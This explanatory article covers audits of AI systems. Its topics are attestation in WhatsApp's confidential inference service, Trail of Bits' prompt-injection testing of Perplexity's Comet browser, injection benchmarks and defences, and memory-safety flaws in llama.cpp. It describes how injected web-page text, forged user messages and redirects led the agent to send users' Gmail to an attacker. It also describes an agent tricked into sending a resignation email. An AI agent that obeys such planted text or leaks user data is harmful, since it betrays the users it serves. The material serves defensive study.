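# Security auditing of AI systems and confidential computing infrastructure

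## What a security audit examines and how attestation works

A security audit of an AI system examines whether particular attackers could steal the system's data or model, change how it behaves, or read what people send to it. An outside firm usually does the audit. The company that runs the system normally commissions the work and agrees with the auditor which parts to examine. Confidential computing is a way of running software inside a processor so that even the owner of the machine cannot read the data. Auditors of a system that uses it must therefore include their own client among the attackers they consider.

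WhatsApp Private Processing, for example, summarises a user's messages with a language model on Meta's servers, and Meta designed it so that its own engineers could not read the messages. Six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent twelve engineer-weeks examining the service in February 2025, before its launch (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, 2025).

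### Kinds of review

The consultants spent two of the twelve weeks on a design review. They read Meta's documents, questioned its engineers, and listed the system's components, the boundaries between them and the potential attackers. A design review can find flaws that would make a system fail even if it were programmed perfectly, but it can't show whether the code follows the design. For example, Meta's documents specified version 1.3 of the TLS encryption protocol, while the code used version 1.2.

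Code review catches that kind of mismatch. Reviewers read the source code, and often the configuration files, looking for errors that nobody has yet triggered. Their conclusions apply to the version they read. At Meta, reviewers spent four weeks on the phone apps and server applications, and six weeks on the confidential computing infrastructure as Meta had deployed it.

In a penetration test, the tester attacks a running system. The WhatsApp consultants also did some of this. They booted Meta's virtual machines on host software they had modified to misbehave, and they used fuzzing, which means automatically feeding a program large amounts of malformed input. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed one shows only that this team did not get in during the time it had.

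A language model has to be audited differently, because no line of source code contains the rule it breaks when it misbehaves. Adversarial testers write inputs designed to make the model do something its owner forbids, and record which ones work. Trail of Bits combined this method with a threat model centred on machine learning when it audited Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. A model that resists the recorded attacks may still fail when they are reworded.

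In a formal proof, an analyst describes a protocol mathematically, states a property such as "no attacker learns this key", and proves that it holds for every possible run of the description. *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP* (2024) applies this method to the AMD technology that WhatsApp uses. A proof gives a stronger conclusion than any tester can offer, but it covers only what the analyst put into the description. A description of the messages that a chip exchanges would ordinarily leave out the wiring that carries data inside the chip. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) found a way to break SEV-SNP from software through that wiring.

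Business customers most often receive control reports, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor gives an opinion on whether a company has certain security procedures and follows them. An auditor who confirms that engineers review each other's code may not have looked for flaws in that code.

### Scope, threat model and findings

Every audit has a scope, the list of parts that the auditor agrees to examine. Hess and colleagues left out AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware, the relay service that Fastly runs for Meta, and most of the open-source software that runs the language model. They considered how a failure in one of those parts would affect the parts in scope, but did not look for such failures.

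The threat model defines which attackers an audit considers and what access they have, so it can determine whether a weakness counts as a flaw. In the security notice *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD acknowledges that privileged attackers with physical access to a motherboard might read or alter protected memory. AMD plans no fix because its published threat model for SEV-SNP excludes that attack. The WhatsApp threat model includes Meta engineers with lasting physical access to the servers. Meta therefore promises protection against people whom its chip supplier does not promise to stop, and must provide that protection through locks, seals and control over which chips it uses. The consultants recommended such measures in an appendix but did not attempt any physical tampering themselves.

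A finding is one numbered weakness. In the Trail of Bits format, each finding has a description, a scenario showing how someone might exploit it, short-term and long-term recommendations, and ratings for severity and difficulty. Severity is rated informational, low, medium or high. A high rating means the flaw could affect many users and have serious reputational, legal or financial consequences. Difficulty measures how hard the attack is. The definition of low severity includes any risk that "is not one the client has indicated is important", so the client's priorities affect the rating, and counts of high-severity findings may not be comparable between companies.

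Chip makers more often publish a single CVSS score out of ten, which combines harm and difficulty. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* gives a medium score of 5.3 to a flaw that lets an attacker overwrite a guest's memory by making a memory module appear larger than it is. The potential damage to integrity is high, but the attack is complex and requires high privileges, which lowers the score. Hess and colleagues use a similar attack as the first step in the attack scenario for their seventh finding, which they rate high in both severity and difficulty. The two ratings do not really conflict, but someone who reads only "medium" in AMD's bulletin would misjudge what the flaw could do to WhatsApp.

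After the client fixes the reported problems, the auditor may return for a fix review and mark each finding resolved, partially resolved or unresolved. Trail of Bits spent five engineer-days on its fix review for WhatsApp in April and May 2025. A fix review is much narrower than the original audit, and "resolved" means that the repair addresses the finding as written. Hess and colleagues also warn readers not to treat their findings as a complete list of the system's flaws.

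### What an AI deployment adds

An AI service has all the weak points of ordinary server software and several more. In the talk *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, Bursell, the executive director of the field's industry body, lists the places where someone could interfere: the training data, the model in training, the model being deployed, the model in service, the user's question and the answer.

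The model weights are the most valuable item for a thief, and encryption alone cannot protect them while the model is running. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explains that the processor must multiply the user's input by the weights to produce an answer, so it needs both in readable form. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting it, is still too slow for models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Weight files can also endanger the machine that loads them. WhatsApp's servers originally stored models as pickle files, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it.

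A user's prompt may contain private messages, and it can leak through a log file or, to a lesser extent, through the size of the encrypted answer. Many services also add text from other sources, such as documents from a database, cached conversations or web pages. Each source adds a route by which private data can leave the protected area and a place where an attacker can hide a prompt injection. If the model can call tools, for example to send an email or open a page, it can carry out the injected instruction.

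Accelerators, the graphics processors (GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic, are separate from the main processor, so weights and prompts have to travel between the two. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements. In one, the accelerator has its own isolation, encryption and proof of identity, as NVIDIA's H100 does. In the other, hardware restricts an ordinary accelerator so that only the protected software can reach it. They call the second arrangement "not airtight" because data crosses to the accelerator unencrypted.

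### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor where code can use readable data while the rest of the machine can access only encrypted memory. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published for comment in May 2026, defines a TEE by its isolation from privileged system software, including the operating system and the hypervisor. The hypervisor creates virtual machines and divides the hardware among them. In an ordinary cloud, it can read everything that customers run.

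Some TEEs hold a single program, while a confidential virtual machine (CVM) holds a whole guest operating system and its applications, so developers don't have to rewrite their software. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) describes CVMs as protecting the guest from an untrusted host by encrypting its state and limiting what privileged software can do to it. In AMD's version, SEV-SNP, a small security processor on the chip manages a separate encryption key for each virtual machine, and a hardware table records which machine owns each page of memory, so that the hypervisor cannot swap or alter pages unnoticed. Intel's equivalent is TDX, which calls each protected machine a trust domain. The drawback of CVMs is that they contain a full kernel and its drivers, and a flaw in any of these is inside the protected area.

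The NIST draft also distinguishes between "trust", "trusted" and "trustworthy". Trust is confidence that something will behave as expected. A component is trusted if something else relies on it for a critical requirement, and trustworthy if it deserves that reliance. The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything on which a security claim relies, whether or not it is trustworthy. Confidential computing removes the hypervisor and the operator's staff from the TCB, but the chip, its firmware and all the software inside the TEE remain. Audits are one way to find out whether those parts are trustworthy.

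### Attestation, step by step

Isolation by itself does not help a remote user. Bursell points out that if you do not trust someone to leave your program alone, you have no reason to believe them when they say it is running in a TEE. Attestation replaces their word with evidence that the chip signs. With AMD's hardware and a client such as the WhatsApp app, attestation works as follows.

1. The hypervisor loads the starting image of the virtual machine, and the security processor creates a fresh key to encrypt that machine's memory.
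2. The security processor computes a cryptographic hash of what the hypervisor loaded. This is the measurement. If one bit of the image changes, so does the hash.
3. The software inside the machine requests an attestation report and supplies some data to go into it. That data includes a hash of the public key that the machine will use for encrypted connections, and a nonce, a random number that the client has just sent. The security processor adds the measurement and the firmware's patch level, and signs the whole with a key unique to that chip and that patch level.
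4. The server sends the report to the client along with AMD's certificate for the signing key. The client follows the chain of certificates up to AMD's root key, a copy of which came with the app.
5. The client compares the contents with what it will accept: an approved measurement, a recent enough patch level, debugging switched off, and its own nonce.
6. If everything matches, the client sends its data, encrypted so that only the holder of the attested key can read it. If anything fails, it closes the connection.

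Without a nonce, an attacker who broke into one protected machine could keep its attestation report and key and use them to impersonate the machine for as long as clients accepted them.

Model weights usually reach a TEE through more steps, because their owner is not there to check a report. The NIST draft gives an example on Intel hardware. The protected machine generates a key pair and includes the public key in its evidence. A verification service checks the evidence and issues a signed token, which the machine presents to a key broker. If the token satisfies the owner's policy, the broker obtains the decryption key from a key store, which applies its own policy. The broker then encrypts that key so that only the machine's private key can decrypt it. NIST uses the term "relying party" for the side that decides whether to release a secret, which in the WhatsApp case is the app on the phone.

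"Attestation" has a looser meaning outside hardware security. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* applies it to assurances about a model's performance, fairness or robustness, none of which a signed measurement supports.

### An old patch level

The patch level is easy to overlook. Suppose AMD has fixed a serious firmware flaw in patch level 8 (an invented number), so a client requires level 8 or higher. Three servers reply, all running the approved software.

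| What the client checks | Server A | Server B | Server C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | approved | approved | approved |
| Nonce | matches | matches | matches |
| Patch level in the report | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Patch level in AMD's certificate | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Result | accept | reject | reject |

Server B has old firmware and reports this accurately, so the client rejects it even though its software is correct. The flaw that level 8 fixed might let the operator read everything the software handles.

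Server C also has old firmware, but an attacker has used the flaw to take control of it and has written a false level of 9 into the report. The signature is genuine, but a client can detect the false level from the signing key's certificate. Firmware at level 5 can derive the chip's keys only for level 5 and below, and AMD's certificate for the level 5 key records that level. A client that reads only the report would accept server C. WhatsApp's app did this until Trail of Bits reported the problem in its eighth finding, and Meta fixed it by making the app compare the level in the report with the level in the certificate. In practice there are four levels to compare, one for each layer of firmware and microcode.

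Even this check can fail on AMD's Zen 3 chips. Researchers disturbed the voltage to attack the security processor's bootloader and extracted signing keys for any patch level they chose, including future ones. The certificate proves nothing if an attacker has keys obtained this way, and Hess and colleagues advised Meta to use only newer chips.

The NIST draft is inconsistent on the same point. According to the text, the key broker will release the model's key only if the requesting machine's TCB is current, but the accompanying sample policy sets "enforce_tcb_upto_date" to false. Read literally, that policy would release the key to server B. It is a demonstration in a draft, and NIST may well correct it, but a reader who copied the policy would lose the protection that the text describes.

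### From a measurement to a reason for trust

A correct measurement shows the client that the server is running a particular image, but not that the image is safe. A company could produce a valid attestation for software that copies every message to a file. An image can also load code or data after the chip has measured it. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that WhatsApp's machines read a configuration file after the measurement, and that an insider could have used the file to load malicious code while the attestation remained valid.

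A transparency log connects a measurement to something people can inspect. It is a public list, and a company can add entries to it but cannot quietly remove them. WhatsApp's app accepts a measurement only with signed proof that it is in such a log, which Cloudflare monitors. Meta could still publish a malicious image, but the image's measurement would have to appear in the public log before the app would accept it.

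The second mechanism is a reproducible build, which is needed because most reviewers read source code, while the chip measures the finished program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a process in which one party builds the program and publishes it, the others build it again from the same source, and everyone compares the results. Every stage, from the compiler to the packaging of the final image, has to give identical output, and few projects of this size manage that. Without a reproducible build, outsiders have to reverse-engineer the finished program or trust the company's claim that it came from the source they read. An audit gives an opinion on one version of the source, and users can rely on that opinion only if the log and the build tie that version to the measurement on the server.

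### Three parties who do not trust each other

In *Confidential Inference Systems*, Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a threat model with three parties. The data owner sends prompts and wants to hide both the prompts and the answers from the other two parties. The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and architecture. The service provider supplies the machines and wants to be able to show that it can't see the data or the model. Each party treats the others as attackers, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that an attacker controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the host machine, the network and the storage. One company can fill two of these roles, as Meta does for WhatsApp by supplying the model and running the servers.

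The program inside the TEE handles every party's secrets, so each party needs to be able to read its source code, and the program cannot contain secrets of its own. No party can simply trust a copy that another party built. Security also depends on where the weights' decryption key is stored. If the model owner uses the cloud provider's key service, an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without touching the TEE. Keeping the key on the owner's own machine removes that risk, but the owner then has to build a secure key service. Keeping the key inside the TEE is safer still but harder to engineer.

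Pattern Labs and Anthropic divide the risks into systemic and introduced ones. Systemic risks come with the standard components a company builds on, such as a side channel in the processor, a flaw in the accelerator's isolation, an attestation key stolen from the manufacturer, or a broken cipher. The company can watch for disclosures and install patches quickly, but it can rarely repair the fault itself. Introduced risks come from how the company puts the components together. It might leave debug mode available, write a key policy that is too permissive, or let an attacker into the environment where it builds the image. To reduce introduced risks, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend careful design, security reviews, and hiring a team to simulate attacks.

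The distinction between systemic and introduced risks is useful, though the two combine in practice. Server C is dangerous because of a systemic flaw that AMD has already fixed, and only a careless client, which is an introduced risk, leaves it exploitable. Retired software creates the same problem. If a company withdraws a faulty image but forgets to remove its measurement from the key policy, an attacker can start the old image, pass attestation with a genuine measurement, and exploit the known flaw to reach the weights.

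An audit of one company's service mostly finds risks that the company introduced. Trail of Bits concluded that the problems at WhatsApp were gaps in implementation and deployment, and that the idea of a trusted execution environment (TEE) was sound. The audit's 28 findings support the first conclusion well, but the second has weaker support because AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware was outside the scope.

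## Perplexity's Comet browser: testing an AI agent for prompt injection

Comet is a web browser with an AI assistant in its sidebar. The assistant can read the page on screen, search the user's browsing history, open other pages, click, and type. Perplexity, the AI search company that makes Comet, hired Trail of Bits to test the security of these AI features before launch. Trail of Bits did the audit in April 2025 and described the results in *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026). The auditors built five working attacks. In each one, a user asked the assistant to summarise a web page that an attacker controlled, and the assistant sent the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server.

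### Why a browser agent is exposed

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a web page as one sequence. The developer can label each part, but the labels are also text, so an attacker can imitate them. The programmer Simon Willison calls this the core problem of prompt injection. Developers train models to ignore commands that appear in web pages, and the models usually do, but training does not guarantee this the way a rule in a conventional program would.

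A prompt injection can do little more than corrupt the answer if a model can only answer questions, but a browser agent can also fetch private data and send it out. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a general threat model based on tests of several AI browsers. It divides this kind of data theft into three steps: text from a hostile page enters the chat, private data from a site where the user is logged in enters the same chat, and the agent makes a web request that contains the private data. Blocking any one of these steps would stop the theft.

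Ordinary browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading the content of another. An agent can get round this policy because it reads both sites itself. The browsers that Trail of Bits tested also attached the user's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in, to the agent's requests. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) compared seven AI browsers and found that their makers had decided very differently what the agent may reach. According to the University of Washington, where both researchers work, four of the seven give attackers ways round the policy, and the team carried out a working attack on one.

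### Mapping the routes

Trail of Bits calls its threat-modelling method TRAIL. The analysts first list the components in scope (Trail of Bits, 2025). They draw a trust boundary wherever a security control restricts, or should restrict, a connection between components, and group the components that share boundaries into trust zones. For each connection that crosses a boundary, they ask which kinds of attacker could use it and write a scenario. They then investigate the scenarios further to produce findings. The aim is to catch a design weakness before it causes many separate bugs.

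The auditors identified two main zones in Comet. The user's computer held the browser profiles, cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers held the chat and agent sessions. The assistant's tools connected the two zones by fetching web addresses, controlling the browser and searching the history. The model's output determined when data moved through these connections, whereas a programmer decides this in a conventional application. Because the model read text that a stranger might have written, the auditors had to assume that the author of any web page might be able to operate the tools, which is the main change that machine learning makes to this kind of threat model.

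The map also helped them choose which attacks to build, because it showed where private data from a logged-in session could get out. Trail of Bits' later general model has four zones and treats each website as a separate one, so a transfer from Gmail to an attacker's site counts as a boundary crossing.

### Four techniques and one route out

All four techniques made hostile text look like something the agent had a reason to obey. Because the user had asked for a summary, the agent often accepted a page's own directions on how to summarise it. It was also more likely to comply when instructions on a page were presented as a security measure, such as a test for bots. For the other two techniques, the auditors formatted text to resemble either the developer's system instructions or a message from the user. In one exploit, a forged user message claimed to give the agent permission to share personal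 information, and a second page then used that permission.

The forged permission worked because Comet let the model infer the user's consent from text. Trail of Bits recommends that developers assign separate levels of trust to system instructions, user input and outside content, with different validation rules for each. Permission to share data should therefore come from a control that no web page can write to, such as a button in the browser's interface.

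In four of the five exploits, the hostile page contained instructions to fetch more pages, and one of those addresses redirected to Gmail. The browser was already logged in, so Gmail returned the user's messages. The agent treated them as material to process and submitted them to the attacker's server, in one version as part of a web address. In the remaining exploit, the agent followed an instruction on the page to open Gmail. None of the exploits required the user's password. A browser that checked where each redirect ended would have caught the four that used redirects, and a page-fetching tool without access to the user's cookies would have received Gmail's login screen.

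### What Perplexity changed

Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, credits the auditors with helping the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits' account does not include a review of the fixes and refers readers to Perplexity's own publications for details.

Later tests suggest that Perplexity's earlier repairs were narrow. About a month after Comet's launch, Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported a prompt injection flaw in it (Chaikin and Sahib, *Agentic Browser Security*). Tom's Hardware reported that Comet was passing part of the web page to its model without distinguishing the page's text from the user's request. An attacker could use a Reddit post to take over a user's Perplexity account if the user asked Comet to summarize the page. Perplexity tried to fix the flaw, but according to Willison, the fixes later failed and the vulnerability remained.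 Most likely, Perplexity had blocked the attacks the auditors demonstrated without fixing their common cause.

Perplexity gave a fuller answer in November 2025. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that checks outside content as it reaches the agent. Developers flag every tool that can return untrusted material, including web pages, emails, calendar events and uploaded files. When the agent calls a flagged tool, a small model trained to recognise injections examines the result while the main model plans its next step. The filter reads the raw content rather than another model's summary, because injected text could have influenced the summary. It doesn't cover instructions hidden in images.

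The filter achieved an F1 score of 90.4% on the team's own test pages. F1 falls both when a detector misses attacks and when it flags innocent pages. The best general-purpose model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 86.3%. The detectors' average accuracy fell from about 90% to 81% when a page contained three harmless elements that resembled attacks, and attacks written in several languages were the hardest type to catch. Researchers at the security company Lasso reported getting past the filter 36% of the time after a few hours with standard techniques, according to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*. This is compatible with the filter's F1 score, since an attacker can concentrate on the cases that a detector handles worst.

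### A success rate in place of a bug

The auditors of WhatsApp found that its app ignored the patch level in AMD's certificate. That flaw occurred every time the code ran, and a reviewer could confirm the repair by reading the new code. A prompt injection can't be traced to particular lines of code in this way, and its results can vary because models usually choose their words partly at random and small changes to a page can alter what they do. One of the Comet exploits worked only because the auditors had accidentally misspelled three words. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who had started with the correct spelling might have reported that the agent resisted this attack.

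The result of such a test is therefore the fraction of attempts that succeed for a particular attacker with a given amount of information and time. Trail of Bits does not report any success rates for Comet or how many days its team spent, so the five exploits show that theft was possible but not how often it would have worked.

One large public measurement comes from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan and sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attacker generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and conceal that action from the user in its final reply. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5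 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successful attacks did not always work when repeated on the same model, but at least half of the repeats succeeded for the Claude and GPT models.

An attacker can repeat an attack that has only a 0.5% success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at 0.5% | Chance of at least one success at 8.5% |
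|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 58.9% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 99.99% |
| 500 | 91.8% | over 99.99% |

At a 0.5% success rate per attempt, an attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded at least once by the 139th attempt. The attempts can also be on different victims. If 10,000 people ask their agents to summarise the same hostile page, about 50 thefts would be expected under the formula's assumptions.

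The competition's data show that the assumption of independence is only rough. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, or 324 per scenario on average. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, attackers would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Some tasks were evidently much easier to hijack than others, although participants also chose where to focus their effort. For a developer, the number of scenarios broken is as useful as the average rate, because it shows which uses of the agent are unsafe.

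The competition rates don't directly measure the risk to ordinary users either. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their figures as an upper bound for attacks that must succeed in one turn, and warn against using them to measure security in real deployments.

### How much effort changes the result

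Perplexity has since measured the effect of repeated attacks on newer models. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) started from injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers placed these injections in a sandbox with realistic tasks and synthetic private data, and tested seven models as agents on 1,024 tasks. If the original injection failed, a second AI system studied what the agent had done and rewrote the attack, for up to 64 attempts in all.

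| Model acting as the agent | Original injection | After up to 64 attempts | Adapted attacks that had to change files, messages or other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
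| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The original injections succeeded least often against GPT-5.5, but adapted attacks succeeded against it on twice as many tasks as against Sonnet 5. A developer who tested only with recorded attacks would have ranked the two models in the wrong order. More encouragingly, the last column shows that the two strongest models were much harder to manipulate into changing something than into giving a false answer. However, the experiment tested models in a sandbox, and a finished browser may add filters and confirmation steps. Perplexity also has an interest in the result, because the same paper presents its new detectors.

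Tests show that finished products are still vulnerable despite those extra layers. In June 2026 the security company LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak sensitive data by presenting the request as part of a game, and most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month (Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). The six tools included Comet and OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas (Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*). The following month, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome was one of the targets (Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*).

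### What developers publish

Developers' own disclosures are hard to compare. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains the company's method in some detail. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack its browser agent, rewarding the model for successful attacks. The attacker can try an injection in a simulator, read the agent's private reasoning, and revise its text before committing to a final version. In one case, it planted an email that caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against the successful attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users. The post gives no success rate from before or after that training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

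*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by an outside firm, Gray Swan. The firm inserted text written by its automated attacker, Shade, into 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents, then checked whether the model carried out the attacker's goal in its next turn. The report warns that comparisons between developers are unreliable because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models. The sample is also small, so even if all 85 attacks failed, the true attack success rate could be as high as about 3.5% (at 95% confidence, assuming independent trials).

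Many developers test their models before launch on private benchmarks, a practice Zhang and colleagues criticise because outsiders cannot reproduce the figures. Public benchmarks avoid this problem, but developers can train against them. Security vendors also publish figures, though they have a commercial interest in the results. PromptArmor reports that the attacks in its *FrontierBreach* benchmark succeeded against frontier models from every provider, and describes it as the only benchmark known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, a clean result for Carbon on any other test may reflect the test's weakness rather than the model's security.

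### Whether the flaw can be removed

OpenAI expects that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and aims to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) draws a stricter conclusion from much the same premise. It argues that filters and attempts to separate instructions from content make a successful attack less likely but don't eliminate this type of attack, and that even a very low failure rate is unacceptable for an agent with access to email, banking or company software. The two differ over what to compare the flaw with. A bank can tolerate some fraud because it can limit and refund the losses, but nobody can undo the copying of a mailbox. The table of repeated attempts also shows that a low failure rate gives little protection against a persistent attacker.

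Filtering is the easiest defence to add, but it has two drawbacks. The first is false alarms. The best general-purpose detector that Chen and colleagues tested, GPT-6 Astra, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages, which would make a browser tiresome to use if it blocked each one. Perplexity's small specialised detector flagged between 1.35% and 7.40%, though it had the advantage of being trained on pages from the same collection as the test. The second drawback is false confidence. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, it had correctly identified the same page as an attack in a separate test. Evidently, a model can recognise an attack when asked to look for one and still follow it during another task. A separate detector that can halt the agent is therefore safer than relying on the agent to detect the attack itself.

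Asking users to confirm helps with actions they recognise as serious. Atlas, for example, asks before it completes a purchase or sends an email. In the Comet exploits, the agent only opened pages and submitted text to a website, and users asked to confirm every such action would soon click "yes" out of habit. Trail of Bits similarly doubts that showing users the exact text the model is about to read would help, since few people will check a long document.

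Restricting permissions is the most promising approach because it does not depend on the model's judgement. The simplest version runs the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. OpenAI offers a logged-out mode in Atlas and recommends it whenever a task doesn't require an account. A logged-out agent can't leak the user's email, but it also can't do many of the tasks people want an agent for.

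Trail of Bits proposes a more flexible rule that extends the same-origin policy. The browser keeps a list of the sites whose content has entered the chat. While the list is empty, the agent may contact any site. Once it contains one site, the agent may contact only that site, and once it contains two, the agent may make no requests. This rule would have stopped the Comet exploits from reaching Gmail, provided that the browser also applied it to redirects. The drawback is that the agent could no longer check a hotel's website against the dates in a user's email.

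Even this rule doesn't fully protect users when a single site holds both private data and messages from strangers. Trail of Bits sent an Instagram user a hostile direct message, and when the user asked for a summary, the agent collected contact names and parts of other messages. It could pass them to the attacker through Instagram's own chat, without contacting a second site. To prevent that, a browser would have to distinguish between authors within a page, but most websites don't identify authors in a form that a browser could use to enforce such a rule.

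## llama.cpp and server firmware: flaws beneath the model

The Comet exploits worked through text that the model read. A model also depends on an inference engine, which is the program that loads the weights and does the arithmetic, and on the server where that program runs. An attacker who controls either can copy the weights, read users' prompts or change the answers without fooling the model.

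llama.cpp is an open-source inference engine that lets people run language models on their own hardware. Tokarev and Itach (2026), in *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, describe ten vulnerabilities in it, which they presented at the security conference DEF CON 34 in August 2026. Both work for the data security company Cyera. Ollama, LM Studio, GPT4All and hundreds of smaller projects use llama.cpp as their engine, so a single flaw can reach the users of many products. Some organisations, such as defence contractors and trading firms, run models locally because their data is too sensitive to send to an outside provider.

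### Errors in handling memory

llama.cpp is written in C and C++, languages in which programmers reserve and release memory by hand. The flaws come from familiar mistakes in doing so. In a use-after-free, the program releases a block of memory but keeps its address and reads from it later, when an attacker may have filled the block with other data. In an integer overflow, a calculation gives a number too large for the space set aside for it, and the computer keeps only the lower digits. If that number is a size, the program may reserve too little memory and then write past the end. In an out-of-bounds read, the program reads beyond the end of a block, which can expose whatever lies there.

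The two highest-scoring flaws are use-after-frees in llama-server, the part of llama.cpp that accepts prompts over a network. By default, it requires no password. The flaws affect only servers configured to unload the model after a set period without requests.

1. A request arrives. A worker thread, one of several parts of the program that run at the same time, checks that the server is awake and begins to read the request. A long request keeps it busy for a while.
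2. Meanwhile the main thread reaches the end of the idle period and releases the model's memory. It fails to erase the address where worker threads look for the vocabulary, a table for converting text into numbers.
3. The attacker sends many messages of about 17,800 bytes, nearly the size of the released block, so that the system may store one of them there.
4. The worker looks up the vocabulary at the old address and reads the attacker's data.

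In roughly one attempt in a hundred, Tokarev and Itach made the server read from an address they had chosen, but they did not go on to run their own code. To do that, they would also have had to find where the program sat in memory, which the operating system randomises, and build a fake vocabulary that survived further reads. MITRE's public record, *llama.cpp b7492–b9060 Use-After-Free RCE via llama-server* (2026), describes the flaw as allowing attackers to execute arbitrary code. That is a reasonable prediction, but the experiment did not demonstrate it.

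According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43631*, the attacker must also hit a narrow window as the server goes to sleep. Each attempt needs a new idle period. If the operator sets that period to five minutes, a hundred attempts take more than eight hours, and other users' requests would keep resetting the idle timer. The MITRE record scores the flaw 9.2 ("critical") under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 ("high") under CVSS 3.1. The second server flaw has the same cause. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-43632 Detail*, six other types of request lead to the released vocabulary.

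The researchers got further on Android, where many app developers had copied llama.cpp's sample code. If a user left the chat screen while the model was working, the app could release memory that a background thread was still using. Tokarev and Itach filled the freed 648 bytes with a fake object and used it to run code with the app's permissions, which would let an attacker read the app's private files.

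### Code reading and fuzzing

Tokarev and Itach found the use-after-frees by reading code. They traced normal operation on a single thread, then set two threads side by side on a timeline and looked for a moment when one could release memory that the other was using. When they found such a moment, they checked whether they could produce that timing and built a test. AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it accesses released memory, confirmed the server flaw. The researchers don't mention using fuzzing or AI tools to find the flaws.

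A fuzzer usually alters valid inputs at random and records any altered input that crashes the program. Better fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep altering the inputs that reach new parts. Fuzzing suits a file parser because the same bad file will usually cause the same crash. It is less suited to the server flaw, which depends on when requests arrive and appears only with one option switched on. A clean fuzzing result for llama.cpp's file parser would therefore be weak evidence that its server is secure.

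### Why model files are untrusted input

People download models from public sites, and other users publish compressed versions within days of a major release. A program that opens one of these files may be processing input from a stranger.

The danger is clearest with pickle, the format in which WhatsApp's servers originally stored models. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding a Python object, and one kind of instruction calls a function that the file names. An attacker can write a file that names the function for running operating system commands and supplies the command. Pickle is designed to work this way, so fixing bugs in Python can't make it safe to open a pickle file from an untrusted source.

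GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, is a safer design because it holds only data. However, llama.cpp decides how much memory to reserve from the file's header, which lists the number, type and dimensions of the model's tensors, the arrays that contain the weights. An attacker can use a false header to exploit errors in that calculation. One of the project's advisories, reproduced by the vulnerability tracker Intruder, describes such an error. llama.cpp stores sizes as 64-bit numbers, which cannot exceed 2⁶⁴ − 1. If a header describes a tensor of 2⁶⁴ + 4,194,304 bytes, the calculation drops the 2⁶⁴ and gives a size of about 4 MB for a tensor that would need over 18 exabytes. When llama.cpp processes the tensor, it writes past the end of the memory it reserved.

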